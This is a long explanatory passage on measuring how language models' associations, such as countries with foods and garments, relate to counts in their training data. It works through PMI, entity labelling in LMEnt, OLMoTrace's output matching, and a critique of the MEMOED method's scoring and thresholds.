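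PMI has no direction, since swapping the two words leaves the formula unchanged. It agrees with P(coffee | country) in this example because it equals log₂ P(coffee | country) − log₂ P(coffee), and the second term is the same for both countries. The two measures can disagree when comparing different products for the same country. If the word "music" appeared in 300,000 documents, 3,000 of which mentioned Brazil, P(music | Brazil) would be 0.30, twice the value for coffee. The PMI would be 0, because music is just as common in documents that don't mention Brazil.

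Both figures are useful. The conditional probability corresponds to the model's plain probability for a product. PMI corresponds to the model's association strength, except that PMI's baseline is the whole corpus instead of the average for other countries.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a product's name appeared in only one document, and that document happened to mention Brazil, its PMI with Brazil would be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, compared with 2.9 bits for coffee. Requiring a minimum number of co-occurrences keeps such cases from filling the top of the list.

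### Nicknames, ambiguous names and pronouns

The examples so far have treated a concept and its name as the same thing, but a search for fixed strings overcounts concepts with ambiguous names and undercounts concepts that writers refer to in several ways. "Java" may mean an Indonesian island, the coffee grown there or a programming language. A Portuguese article about Brazilian coffee contains "Brasil" and "café", and an English one may mention Brazil once and then write "the country" or "its harvest".

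LMEnt, the labelled Wikipedia corpus described earlier, gives a measure of how much this matters. Its labels are identifiers from Wikidata, a public database, and Gottesman and colleagues assigned them by combining three sources of information:

- Hyperlinks. If the words "Buffalo Bills" link to the football team's Wikipedia page, the mention must refer to the team. These links are very reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
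- Entity linking. A trained model reads the surrounding text and decides, for example, whether "Buffalo" means the city or the team, and reports how confident it is.
- Coreference resolution. Another model groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the Bills", "the team" and "their". If a link or the entity-linking model has identified one member of the group, the others can inherit its identity.

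Gottesman and colleagues labelled the entities in each full article before cutting it into chunks for training, so a chunk that contains only "Allen" can carry the label for the quarterback Josh Allen, whose full name is in an earlier chunk. This produced 400 million labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities in 10.5 million chunks. The labelling took five days on eight high-end graphics processors, although the corpus is only about a thousandth of the size of the larger ones in this section. Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 mentions and found three errors, including one that confused a piece of music with an Ingmar Bergman film of the same title.

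Gottesman and colleagues then compared searching by label with searching by name for 1,000 entities. The name searches used the standard name, with or without the aliases listed in Wikidata, and were either case-sensitive or case-insensitive. The versions with the standard name alone approximate what infini-gram and WIMBD do. For each entity and method, they randomly sampled up to 100 of the retrieved chunks and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether the mention referred to the entity. They counted the method with more correct chunks as the better one.

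Searching by label did better than searching by name for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the type of name search. Its precision, the share of retrieved chunks that were correct, stayed above 97% however many chunks it retrieved. Precision fell to 84% for the case-sensitive name search that used only the standard name, and to 27% for the case-insensitive one that included aliases.

Adding aliases made the results worse, although researchers often add them to avoid missing passages. The aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light" and "The Queen City". Paris is much better known as the City of Light, and several other cities call themselves the Queen City, so searching for these aliases also retrieves passages about those cities. "Brasil" is probably a safe alias for Brazil, but it is worth reading a sample of the passages each alias retrieves before including it.

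Searching by name did less badly for very common entities, where the label search usually found between 1 and 25 more correct chunks in a sample of 100 than searching by name. For entities of medium frequency, the label search found at least 20 more in 40% of cases. Country names are among the most common in any corpus, so searching by name may be adequate for Japan but still fail for a regional dish.

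The experiment provides less evidence about pronouns. When Gottesman and colleagues left out coreference resolution, the results hardly changed. But the judge saw each chunk without the rest of its article and often couldn't resolve pronouns such as "his", so it may have rejected correct matches. The test also used only Wikipedia, where hyperlinks identify many of the names. Entity linking on its own still worked reasonably well, which suggests the approach could extend to ordinary web pages.

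#### Mentions and learning in the LMEnt models

Gottesman and colleagues also studied how the form and timing of mentions relate to learning. They tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on questions such as which television network a programme airs on. Among facts whose subject and answer co-occurred very often, those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of training steps in which both appeared under their explicit names than those it got wrong. The gap was small for moderately frequent facts. The rarest facts showed no gap, since all their passages used explicit names.

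A model may learn more from a passage with "Brazil" and "coffee" than from one with "the country" and "the crop", so a count that treats them equally may be misleading. The evidence for this is correlational, however. Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether the form of the mention makes the difference by replacing pronouns and descriptions with names in the training text.

The model forgot even some frequent facts. During training, it lost 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences between checkpoints, and it learned 8% of those with only 1 to 10. It learned the most in the last 20,000 steps, when each step changed its parameters least. A count over the whole corpus doesn't show when the passages appeared, so two concept pairs with equal counts may end up with different associations.

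Strong associations were also harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then had it complete a sentence about the capital. The model was less likely to give the false answer when the subject and the original answer had often appeared together in the training data.

### Matching a model's output word for word

The searches above start from two concepts that the investigator has chosen. A tool can also start from text that the model has written. *OLMoTrace* does this for models from the OLMo family, using infini-gram to search all 3.2 billion documents of their training data. It works in five steps:

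1. It finds every string in the response that also appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A string may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive strings. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens, which gives low values to strings that are long or contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, so a response of 450 tokens yields 23 strings.
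3. It fetches up to ten documents for each string. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping strings, and also merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The query consists of the user's prompt and the whole response.

Suppose a model writes that someone "is probably wearing a silk kimono with a wide sash". Step 1 might find "is probably wearing a" and "silk kimono with a wide" in the training data. Step 2 would favour the second, because "kimono" is rare. The user would see up to ten documents containing that string, even if the corpus had thousands, so the results can't be used as a count. They also won't include a passage that links Japan with kimonos in different wording.

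To check the results, the developers had GPT-4o rate the documents for 98 conversations. It judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant, and 55% of those in the top five. Many of the rest shared a string with the response but covered a different subject or only a broader one.

A relevant match still doesn't show that the model learned from that document. *OLMoTrace* warns against interpreting its results as causes of the model's output. The tool searches for matching text because influence functions would need too much computation for trillions of tokens. This approach assumes that matching passages are likely to be influential. In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool displays a web page with the same words. Many other pages give the same fact in other words, so the model would probably have learned it without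 that page.

Matches are also common in human-written text. Liu and colleagues took human-written documents that were not in their copy of the Pile, and removed from that copy any documents that overlapped heavily with them. For each token in the human-written documents, they found the longest string immediately before it that also appeared in the corpus. The median length was six tokens, and more than 90% of tokens had a match of at least four. Because the people who wrote these documents had not learned to write from the Pile, a match of a few words should be expected by default, and only longer or more unusual matches give reason to suspect copying.

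Matching can also miss the true source of a text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code from known sources after renaming the variables. The tool did better than another method on excerpts of 7 tokens, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower. Each renamed variable broke a long match into short pieces that many unrelated files shared. Replacing "Japan" with "Kyoto" in a sentence about kimonos would break a match in the same way.

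### Comparing retrieved documents with the size of each training stage

Search results usually come with the name of the dataset or training stage that each document belongs to. It is a mistake to assume that the one with the largest share of results is the origin of the behaviour. For example, in *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the *OLMoTrace* method to trace 26,382 English responses in which the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reasoned about moral dilemmas. Of the documents they retrieved, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from mid-training (a shorter stage of further training on selected text) and 2.8% from post-training.

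These figures seem to suggest that the model's moral reasoning comes almost entirely from pretraining. But pretraining also supplied nearly all of the text. The sizes reported in *OLMoTrace* for the same model allow a comparison:

| Stage | Share of retrieved documents | Share of all training documents | Share of all training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 96.4% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
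| Post-training | 2.8% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

Pretraining's share of the retrieved documents was almost the same as a random draw would have given. Post-training documents, however, turned up about 50 times as often as expected from their number, or about 80 times as often as expected from their share of tokens. The result for mid-training is less clear because its share of the retrieved documents is well below its share of all documents but close to its share of tokens, and the index leaves out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data.

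The matches with post-training data also don't establish that post-training taught the model its moral views. Farid and colleagues asked for answers in a set format, with numbered steps of reasoning, an explanation and a decision. Some of the matching strings were standard phrases from this format, such as "Step 1:", or repeated the wording of the prompt. Post-training data contain many worked explanations with similar phrases, and would probably match well whatever the subject. About 86% of the matching text was in the reasoning steps and only about 1% in the decision. Farid and colleagues suggest that the later training stages may match because of how the model expresses its reasoning, and they do not treat the matches as causes.

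Comparing moral dilemmas with another subject, such as cooking, would help to show whether the format or the subject explains the 2.8% figure. If the same model answered cooking questions in the same format and post-training again supplied 2.8% of the documents, the figure would reflect the format. A lower share for cooking would at least suggest that the subject matters.

When the model answered in Russian, a much larger share of the documents came from mid-training and post-training than when it answered in English. This could mean the model relies more on later training when it answers in Russian, or just that the pretraining data contain little Russian text to match. To tell which, one would need to know how much Russian text each stage contains, rather than the stage's total size. The non-English results for this set of dilemmas also rest on only 970 responses in five languages.

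Duplicates also affect the retrieved documents. One of the most frequent sources for English responses was an article on morality and sociology that appeared at two web addresses, with 7,280 matches at each. Counting the addresses separately makes one text look like two independent sources.

Farid and colleagues also report that only about 3.1% of the words in the English responses matched the training data, and they take this as a sign that the model generalises from what it has read rather than reproducing it. This argument is weakened by the tracing method, which discards most matching strings before the overlap is measured, so the full overlap is probably higher. Correct and incorrect answers had nearly the same overlap, which is better evidence that copying does not explain the model's successes.

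## A worked case of countries, foods and clothing in OLMo-7B

The kimono study by Li and colleagues both measures an association and counts passages in the training data. They sampled OLMo-7B's completions, then searched its pretraining corpus, Dolma, for documents that could explain them. Their method, MEMOED ("memorization from pretraining document"), separates items that are closely tied to a particular culture in the corpus from items that the model gives for other reasons.

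### Collecting the foods and garments

The list of cultures and the prompts come from *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which took 110 countries and regions from the World Values Survey and had three models describe a neighbour from each. The models' training data were not public, so *CULTURE-GEN* compared the results with RedPajama, an open re-creation of the data behind LLaMA. Mistral 7B produced a wider range of garments for cultures that appeared more often with clothing words in RedPajama (rank correlation 0.31), but LLaMA 2 produced a narrower range (−0.17). *CULTURE-GEN* recommended OLMo for future work because its corpus is open.

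For the OLMo study, Li and colleagues kept two subjects, food and clothing. A typical prompt was "My neighbor is Indian. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They found 2,370 distinct foods and 1,002 distinct garments in 300 completions per culture for each subject. Their published code also filters the items by the joint probability the model gives to the item and the culture. Once an item is on a culture's list, MEMOED does not weight it by how often the model produced it, so a garment that appears once in 300 completions counts as much as one that appears 100 times.

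Li and colleagues checked the sampling settings by varying the temperature and the number of tokens the model could choose from. The resulting lists overlapped with the originals by more than 90%. But the overlap coefficient they used divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list. A list of 50 items would overlap 100% with a list of 200 that contained all of them, so the check doesn't rule out large changes in the length of the lists.

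### Deciding which documents count

MEMOED retrieves the documents that contain an item and decides for each culture whether a document supports the link. It first calculates what Li and colleagues call the document signal-to-noise ratio:

d_SNR = log₂ [ mentions of this culture / (mentions of all other cultures + ε) ]

A mention is the name of the country or nationality, such as "Japan" or "Japanese". The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A document counts for the culture if it meets either of these conditions:

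- d_SNR is at least 0, and the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the length of OLMo-7B's training sequences.
- d_SNR is between −1 and 0, and no more than two sentences separate the culture and the item.

Take an invented article about wedding clothes that mentions Japan six times, Korea four times, China three times and Vietnam once. It contains the sentence "Japanese brides may wear a white kimono, which Korean guests often photograph." Ignoring ε, the calculation is:

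| Culture | Mentions | Mentions of other cultures | d_SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 | 8 | log₂(6/8) = −0.42 |
| Korea | 4 | 10 | log₂(4/10) = −1.32 |
| China | 3 | 11 | log₂(3/11) = −1.87 |
| Vietnam | 1 | 13 | log₂(1/13) = −3.70 |

Japan's value is between −1 and 0, and "Japanese" is in the same sentence as "kimono", so the article counts for Japan. It doesn't count for Korea, although "Korean" is in that sentence too, because Korea's value is below −1.

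Li and colleagues report a d_SNR of 6.599 for a real document that links India with naan, which means it mentions India about 97 times as often as all other cultures together. "Indian" and "naan" are four tokens apart in it. Another document, with both words in the same sentence, only just qualifies with a d_SNR of −0.982. A document linking China with wonton noodle soup is mainly about Chinese New Year and mentions the soup among the festival's dishes.

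A d_SNR of 0 means that the culture accounts for half of the culture mentions in the document, and −1 means a third. A document can therefore count for at most two cultures. This removes many accidental co-occurrences, such as those in order forms that list every country. But like any co-occurrence count, the rules ignore what a document says about the item, so "Japanese office workers hardly ever wear a kimono" would count as evidence for the link.

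### The contribution score and the threshold

The next step is to calculate a contribution score for each culture that has the item on its list:

contribution score = documents that count for the culture / all documents that contain the item

Suppose the model generates the word "kimono" for 12 cultures, and 10,000 documents contain it. If 5,500 of those documents count toward Japan, 500 toward Korea and 100 toward each of the other ten, the cultures' scores are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.01 respectively.

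MEMOED then checks whether any culture's score stands out from the rest, using a z-score:

z = (the culture's score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

The mean here is 0.058 and the standard deviation is 0.149, so Japan's z-score is (0.55 − 0.058) / 0.149, or about 3.3. Korea's is slightly below zero. Li and colleagues class an item as memorized for a culture if its z-score is at least 2.6, which is higher than about 99.5% of a normal distribution. In this example, the kimono counts as memorized only for Japan. In the real data, biryani had a z-score of 3.86 for India, while roast turkey did not reach the threshold for any culture.

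Z-scores are unstable for small sets, so if the model gives an item for five cultures or fewer, MEMOED instead picks the culture with the highest contribution score, provided that score is above 1/110 (about 0.9%).

### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues divide the links between cultures and items into four kinds:

- **Memorized association.** The item passes the test above for that culture, as with miso soup for Japan and pho for Vietnam.
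- **Diffuse association.** The model gives the item for at least 55 of the 110 cultures. Examples are rice, chicken, jeans and shirts.
- **Cross-culture generalization.** The item is memorized for one culture, but the model gives it for another. Kimonos for Korean neighbours are the main example.
- **Weak association generalization.** The item is a broader version of a memorized one, such as "robe" for "kimono", or a variation on a diffuse one, such as "black t-shirt".

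The picture depends on whether one counts distinct items or responses:

| Kind | Distinct foods (of 2,370) | Share of food responses | Distinct garments (of 1,002) | Share of clothing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | 1,098 | 4.1% | 258 | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | 98 | 79.2% | 110 | 91.1% |
| Cross-culture | none of its own | 11% | none of its own | 4% |
| Weak | 893 | 4.9% | 649 | 3.1% |

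Cross-culture items have no separate count because each is already memorized for another culture. The garment counts add up to 1,017, slightly more than the total, probably because some garments fit more than one definition.

About 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct garments are memorized, but these items seldom appear in the model's completions, most of which repeat a small set of common items. The 46% figure counts each distinct food once, so a dish that the model produced once has the same weight as rice.

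Cultures also vary widely around these averages. Memorized foods make up 42.2% of the responses for Mexico, almost 30% for India, 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago. Only 45 cultures have any memorized clothing items. The United States has many, but nearly 96% of its clothing responses are diffuse items.

Li and colleagues call diffuse items undesirable because they are uninformative, though not necessarily wrong. The clothing prompt is about what the neighbour is *probably* wearing, and a shirt is a sensible guess for most people in most countries. Many diffuse items may show no association at all when measured against a baseline of other cultures.

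To explain why the model prefers these items, Li and colleagues compare how often they and memorized items appear in the corpus. They divide each diffuse item's count by the count of each memorized item, and call the average of the results the item's overshadowing ratio. Items with higher ratios tend to appear for more cultures, with a Spearman correlation of 0.551 for clothing and 0.519 for food. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. Almost all the ratios for clothing are above 1,000.

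Averaging the ratios makes the gap look larger than it typically is. Suppose "shirt" appears 100 million times, and two memorized garments appear 1 million times and 1,000 times. The individual ratios are 100 and 100,000, and their average is 50,050, which depends almost entirely on the rarest garment. The averaging also has no effect on the correlation, because every diffuse item is compared with the same memorized items, so ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by raw count. The correlation therefore shows that more common items appear for more cultures, but it isn't evidence that they displace memorized ones.

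The evidence for where weak associations come from is less convincing. Li and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo-7B to define each memorized item, then matched words in its definitions with the remaining items. If the model defines a kimono as a wrapped-front robe, they trace "robe" to "kimono". But the model has seen the word "robe" in many other contexts and could have produced it without learning anything about kimonos. Cultures with more memorized items didn't have noticeably more weak associations (correlations of −0.03 for food and 0.17 for clothing).

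### Kimonos for Koreans and hijabs for Saudis

OLMo-7B gave kimonos most often for Japan and second most often for South Korea. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had generalised from documents that mention both countries. They collected the relevant documents containing "kimono" and both countries' names, then extracted keywords using topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. The keywords included "fashion", "asian", "traditional", "clothing" and "wedding". An article about Asian wedding fashion could plausibly lead a model to link Korea with kimonos.

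The same analysis is less convincing for other countries. The model also gave kimonos for El Salvador, where the keywords included "martial", "dell", "laptop" and "ryu". Topic modelling will find keywords in almost any set of documents, so finding them doesn't show that the documents led to the generalisation. A better test would include countries that appear with Japan in similar documents but for which the model never gave kimonos. If those documents had the same keywords, shared topics would not explain why the model gave kimonos for some countries and not others.

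"Cross-culture" also doesn't mean the model made a mistake. MEMOED classes the hijab as memorized for Iran, so a Saudi neighbour in a hijab counts as a generalisation from Iran, although many Saudi women wear one. Items memorized for Iran appeared in 6.2% of the clothing responses for Saudi Arabia. Iran probably stands out because so much English-language writing about the hijab concerns Iranian law and protests. The keywords for documents that mention both countries include "rights", "government" and "politics". Similarly, MEMOED assigns biryani to India, so biryani for a Pakistani neighbour counts as cross-culture, although the dish is common in Pakistan.

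Cultures with more food documents in the corpus had their memorized foods appear more often in responses about other cultures (correlation 0.716; for clothing, 0.763). One reason is that a culture with 50 memorized foods has more that can turn up elsewhere than a culture with two. Responses about cultures with fewer food documents contained more of other cultures' foods (−0.521), but the correlation for clothing was close to zero (−0.099).

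### An advantage for frequent cultures

Li and colleagues' main result is that cultures with more documents in the corpus have more memorized items, with a correlation of 0.670 for food and 0.540 for clothing. They conclude that models have difficulty memorizing facts about cultures that rarely appear in the corpus, and cite earlier research in which models forgot facts that did not recur often enough during training.

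Part of this correlation may come from the formula. The contribution score resembles P(culture | item), but the statistic that matches a prompt naming the culture is P(item | culture). The two are related by Bayes' theorem:

P(culture | item) = P(item | culture) × P(culture) / P(item)

Dividing by P(item) stops rice from scoring highly just for being common. But the formula also multiplies by P(culture), the culture's frequency, so if texts about two cultures mention a dish at the same rate, the culture with more text gets the higher score.

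The effect can be very large. According to slides by Li and colleagues, China appears in 173.2 million documents and Trinidad and Tobago in 2.6 million. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 documents about either country counts towards its link with chow mein, and that 300,000 documents contain the term (both figures are invented):

| | China | Trinidad and Tobago |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about the country | 173.2 million | 2.6 million |
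| Documents that count for chow mein | 173,200 | 2,600 |
| Share of the country's documents | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Contribution score | 57.7% | 0.87% |

Someone writing about Trinidad is as likely to mention chow mein as someone writing about China, but China's score is 67 times as high. Trinidad's score is below the 1/110 minimum that applies when the model gives an item for five cultures or fewer.

This affects how to interpret the result for Trinidad. Li and colleagues report that none of the foods OLMo-7B gave for Trinidad were memorized for that country, and they list chow mein and channa (chickpeas) among the items from other cultures. But channa is the filling of doubles, Trinidad's best-known street food, and Chinese dishes are common there. The model may have learned these links from text about Trinidad. MEMOED would be unlikely to detect this, because most documents about either dish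 concern larger countries.

The advantage has exceptions, because a dish that hardly anyone mentions outside one small country would have a high contribution score for that country however little text there is about it. Trinidad's zero therefore also means that none of the model's 300 completions contained such a dish that MEMOED could recognise, which is consistent with the model having learned little about Trinidadian food. Frequency alone also doesn't determine the number of memorized items. Mexico has 57 memorized foods from 60.3 million documents, almost as many as China's 58, whereas New Zealand has none despite 31.4 million documents.

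The correlation of 0.670 thus mixes a real effect of frequency on the model with an effect of the formula, in unknown proportions. Researchers could separate the two, because Li and colleagues have published the identifiers and scores of the documents they classified. Dividing the number of contributing documents by the number that mention the culture, instead of the number that mention the item, would give a score closer to P(item | culture). If frequent cultures still had many more memorized items under this score, the evidence that frequency affects the model would be much stronger.

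### Items that can never pass the threshold

The z-score has an upper limit that depends on how many cultures are in the set. Suppose the model gives an item for *n* cultures, and every contributing document counts for just one of them. That culture has a score of *s* and the rest have 0. The mean is *s*/*n* and the standard deviation is *s*√(*n* − 1)/*n*, so

z = (s − s/n) / (s√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

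No set of scores can produce a higher value. For seven cultures the limit is √6, or 2.45, which is below the threshold of 2.6.

The limit is lower still if cultures share an item, because each high score raises the mean and the standard deviation and so makes the others stand out less. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, analysed this after noticing that z-scores for groups of 14 disk drives never exceeded 3.474. If *k* cultures have equal scores and the rest have 0, the highest possible z-score is √((*n* − *k*)/*k*):

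| Cultures for which the model gives the item | Limit if one stands out | Limit if two stand out equally |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 2.45 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| 15 | 3.74 | 2.55 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 2.65 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by *n*. Chamness and Traylor use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1. This lowers the limits slightly, so one culture can pass only in a set of at least nine, and two equal ones only in a set of at least 17.

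This leaves an odd gap in the rules. Suppose OLMo-7B gives khachapuri, a Georgian cheese bread, for Georgia and five other countries, and 90% of the documents that mention khachapuri count toward Georgia. MEMOED can't class it as memorized, but if the model had given it for one fewer country, a contribution score of 1% could have been enough. Which rule applies may depend on chance, because a rare item can easily appear in one set of 300 completions and not in the next.

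The test is particularly unlikely to classify shared foods and garments as memorized. If Iran and Saudi Arabia had equal scores for the hijab, and the model gave it for 15 cultures in all, the test would classify it as memorized for neither country. The test identifies items that set one culture apart, but a model can also learn that several cultures have the same item.

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 2, which items given for six or seven cultures can reach. The correlations with culture frequency rose slightly, to 0.688 for food and 0.569 for clothing. The overall pattern therefore doesn't depend on the exact threshold, although whether an individual dish counts as an outlier may. Other outlier tests handle shared items better. NIST, the US standards agency, describes one called the generalized ESD test, which repeatedly removes the most extreme value and recalculates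 the statistics, up to a chosen maximum number of outliers. It might recognise a dish that two countries share, but it would still be unreliable for a set of six.

### Human judges and the word "memorized"

Li and colleagues compared MEMOED's classification with the opinions of 257 people who were born in one of eight countries, including Ghana, India and Mexico, and now live in the United States. Three people from the relevant country judged whether each item originated in their culture or was emblematic of it. Agreement, measured as a weighted F1 score from 0 to 1, was 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food.

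A weighted F1 score can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the other. If 80% of the garments were not emblematic, a method that classed nothing as memorized would score 0.71. The clothing result is therefore less impressive than it looks, unless the two classes were close to equal in size. The eight countries also include none of the least-mentioned cultures, for which MEMOED's classifications are most doubtful.

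In two of the disagreements, MEMOED classed the business suit as memorized for Japan and the "western style bridal gown" as memorized for India. Neither garment is emblematic of the country, but Li and colleagues point out that people there often wear them. An investigator who began with a list of traditional dress would have missed both.

The judges were asked only about culture, so their agreement can't show that OLMo-7B learned an item from the documents MEMOED found. MEMOED's only input from the model is which items it generates for each culture. If a model that wasn't trained on Dolma produced the same lists, MEMOED would class the same items as memorized.

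Researchers often use "memorized" to mean that a model reproduces training text word for word. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, define "distributional memorization" as a correlation between a model's output probabilities and the frequency of the data in pretraining. In MEMOED, "memorized" means that the model gives an item for a culture and that an unusually large share of the item's documents are about that culture. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without those documents, so the claim that the documents cause the model to give the item remains untested.

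### A check on a second OLMo model

Li and colleagues acknowledge that counting by whole document is a limitation, because one document may link a culture with an item in several passages. They say they could not reproduce the exact contexts seen in training because OLMo-7B's training batches were in random order. Merullo and colleagues later reconstructed the training sequences of OLMo models, so a new version of the study could count by sequence.

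They also repeated part of the analysis on OLMo-7B-0424, a later version with an updated training procedure and a newer edition of Dolma. For each subject, they chose five cultures for which the new model gave many distinct items and five for which it gave few. The correlation between a culture's frequency and its number of memorized items was 0.829 for food and 0.591 for clothing, both higher than in the original study.

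With ten cultures, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the clothing result could be due to chance. Choosing cultures from the two ends of a ranking can also make a correlation look stronger than it is across the whole set. The food result suggests that the pattern is not specific to one training run. But the check used the same contribution score, so any advantage the formula gives to frequent cultures would also appear in the second model.

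## Testing whether counts predict the model's association

In the kimono study, the scoring formula may have produced part of the correlation between a culture's frequency and the number of its memorized items. A cleaner test measures the model and the corpus separately, then compares the two measurements across many pairs of concepts. How closely they should match depends on how pretraining affects a model.

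### Why a model might reproduce the corpus's frequencies

Pretraining lowers a model's average loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "Colombia is famous for its" appears ten times in a corpus, followed six times by "coffee", three times by "emeralds" and once by "music". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90, while one that gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an average loss of 1.26. The lowest possible average is 0.90, so a model that could fit any set of probabilities would give each continuation a probability equal to its share in the corpus.

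Real models don't have this freedom. They use the same parameters for every context, and they also make predictions for text that never appeared in training. Izzo measured how close the Pythia models come, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × sum over all tokens of |model's probability − share in the corpus|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. In the Colombia example, if a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance would be 0.1.

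The sample consisted of 83,963 strings from the Pile, between 1 and 64 tokens long. Izzo took strings from every range of frequency and length, because most strings in a simple random sample would have occurred only once. For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, which is an almost perfect match between the models and the corpus. That percentage may be different for ordinary text because of how Izzo chose the strings.

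### Short prompts with many possible answers

The closest matches tend to be strings with only one likely continuation, such as fragments of code and web templates that occur millions of times. Many of the worst matches are very rare strings. For example, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the word that follows it has a 100% share. The model spreads its probability over many words, which is more sensible.

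Rarity can't explain all the poor matches. For the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, Izzo found a correlation of +0.81 between the distance and the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how widely they vary, among strings that occur at least 10,000 times. One of the model's worst matches was an XML tag that occurs 18,562 times. The tokens that follow it in the corpus vary as much as an even choice among about 47 tokens, but the model's prediction was as spread out as an even choice among about 970.

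Randomness in training doesn't seem to be the main reason. Izzo compared models from training runs with different random seeds, and the larger ones were closer to each other than to the corpus. Among frequent strings with varied continuations, longer strings had smaller distances (correlation −0.70), perhaps because a longer input lets the model represent a wider range of distributions.

"Brazil is famous for its" resembles the hard case because it is short and has several plausible continuations, such as "coffee", "beaches", "football" and "music". An investigator therefore shouldn't expect the model's probability for "coffee" to equal its share in the corpus, but can still test whether the probability tends to be higher for countries with a higher share. The hard case may not extend far into ordinary prose, since the worst-fitting frequent strings that Izzo lists are mostly code and markup.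 The 12-billion-parameter model also started training with incorrectly specified initial parameters. The prompt about the Japanese neighbour is longer, but it may not occur in the corpus at all, which would leave no share to compare with.

### How to run the test

An investigator might choose 50 countries and 40 products, which gives 2,000 pairs, preferably before looking at the model's answers. A list of only the products that the model produced leaves out pairs that the corpus links but the model doesn't. The investigator then computes the model's association strength for each pair and a matching corpus statistic, such as PMI, and correlates the two. Counts range from zero to millions, so the investigator needs to take their logarithm or use a rank correlation.

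The frequency of each word can create a misleading correlation. "Shirt" appears in many documents about every country, and the model gives it a high probability for every country. The raw counts and raw probabilities would therefore correlate even if the model ignored the country completely. In statistical terms, the word's frequency is a confounder, something that affects both of the quantities being compared. A partial correlation removes its linear effect:

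r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose the model's probabilities correlate at 0.6 with co-occurrence and at 0.6 with the product's frequency, and co-occurrence and frequency correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation between the probabilities and co-occurrence, controlling for frequency, is then 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25, so most of the original 0.6 could come from the product's frequency.

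A regression can control for both words at once:

strength = a + b₁ log(co-occurrences) + b₂ log(country's count) + b₃ log(product's count)

With b₁ = 1 and b₂ = b₃ = −1, the right-hand side is PMI plus a constant. Fitting the coefficients shows whether the model depends on the counts in these proportions or gives extra weight to common words.

The investigator should then fit the regression on some pairs and test it on others. Leaving out whole countries and whole products is safer than leaving out pairs at random. Random pairs aren't enough because a regression fitted to Brazil's pairs with 39 products already captures a lot about Brazil.

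The last step is to compare the result with a simple baseline, such as predicting the same common products for every country, because a result can look accurate and still barely beat the baseline. Merullo and colleagues tried to infer how often two terms co-occurred in training from measurements of the model. They fitted their method on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, and tested it on OLMo-7B with kinds of fact that they had left out of the fitting. The estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count 68% of the time, compared with 67% for guessing the average count. When they fitted the method on OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J, it scored 76%, compared with 57% for guessing the average.

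### Word frequency during training

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used a regression of this kind on more than 1,400 checkpoints. They collected words in sentences that didn't appear in the models' training data, and predicted each word's log-probability from three things:

- its overall frequency in the corpus
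- its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the four words before it
- how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words

Early in training, the models mostly predicted common words, and the regression explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in their log-probabilities. The weight on overall frequency then fell, and the weight on 5-gram probability rose. The regression became less accurate but still explained at least half of the variation, even for the largest models. It did almost as well on words that Michaelov and colleagues had left out of the fitting.

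The 98% figure describes only models that had barely begun to learn. The later checkpoints are more useful here, and they gave common words a higher probability than the counts would predict, even after accounting for the 5-gram probability. This could contribute to OLMo-7B's preference for shirts and jeans over rarer garments, although the study didn't test prompts about countries.

### Counting documents for factual questions

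Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested the effect of co-occurrence on factual questions at a much larger scale than before in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They ran an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors.

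BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The smaller LMEnt models later showed a similar relationship.

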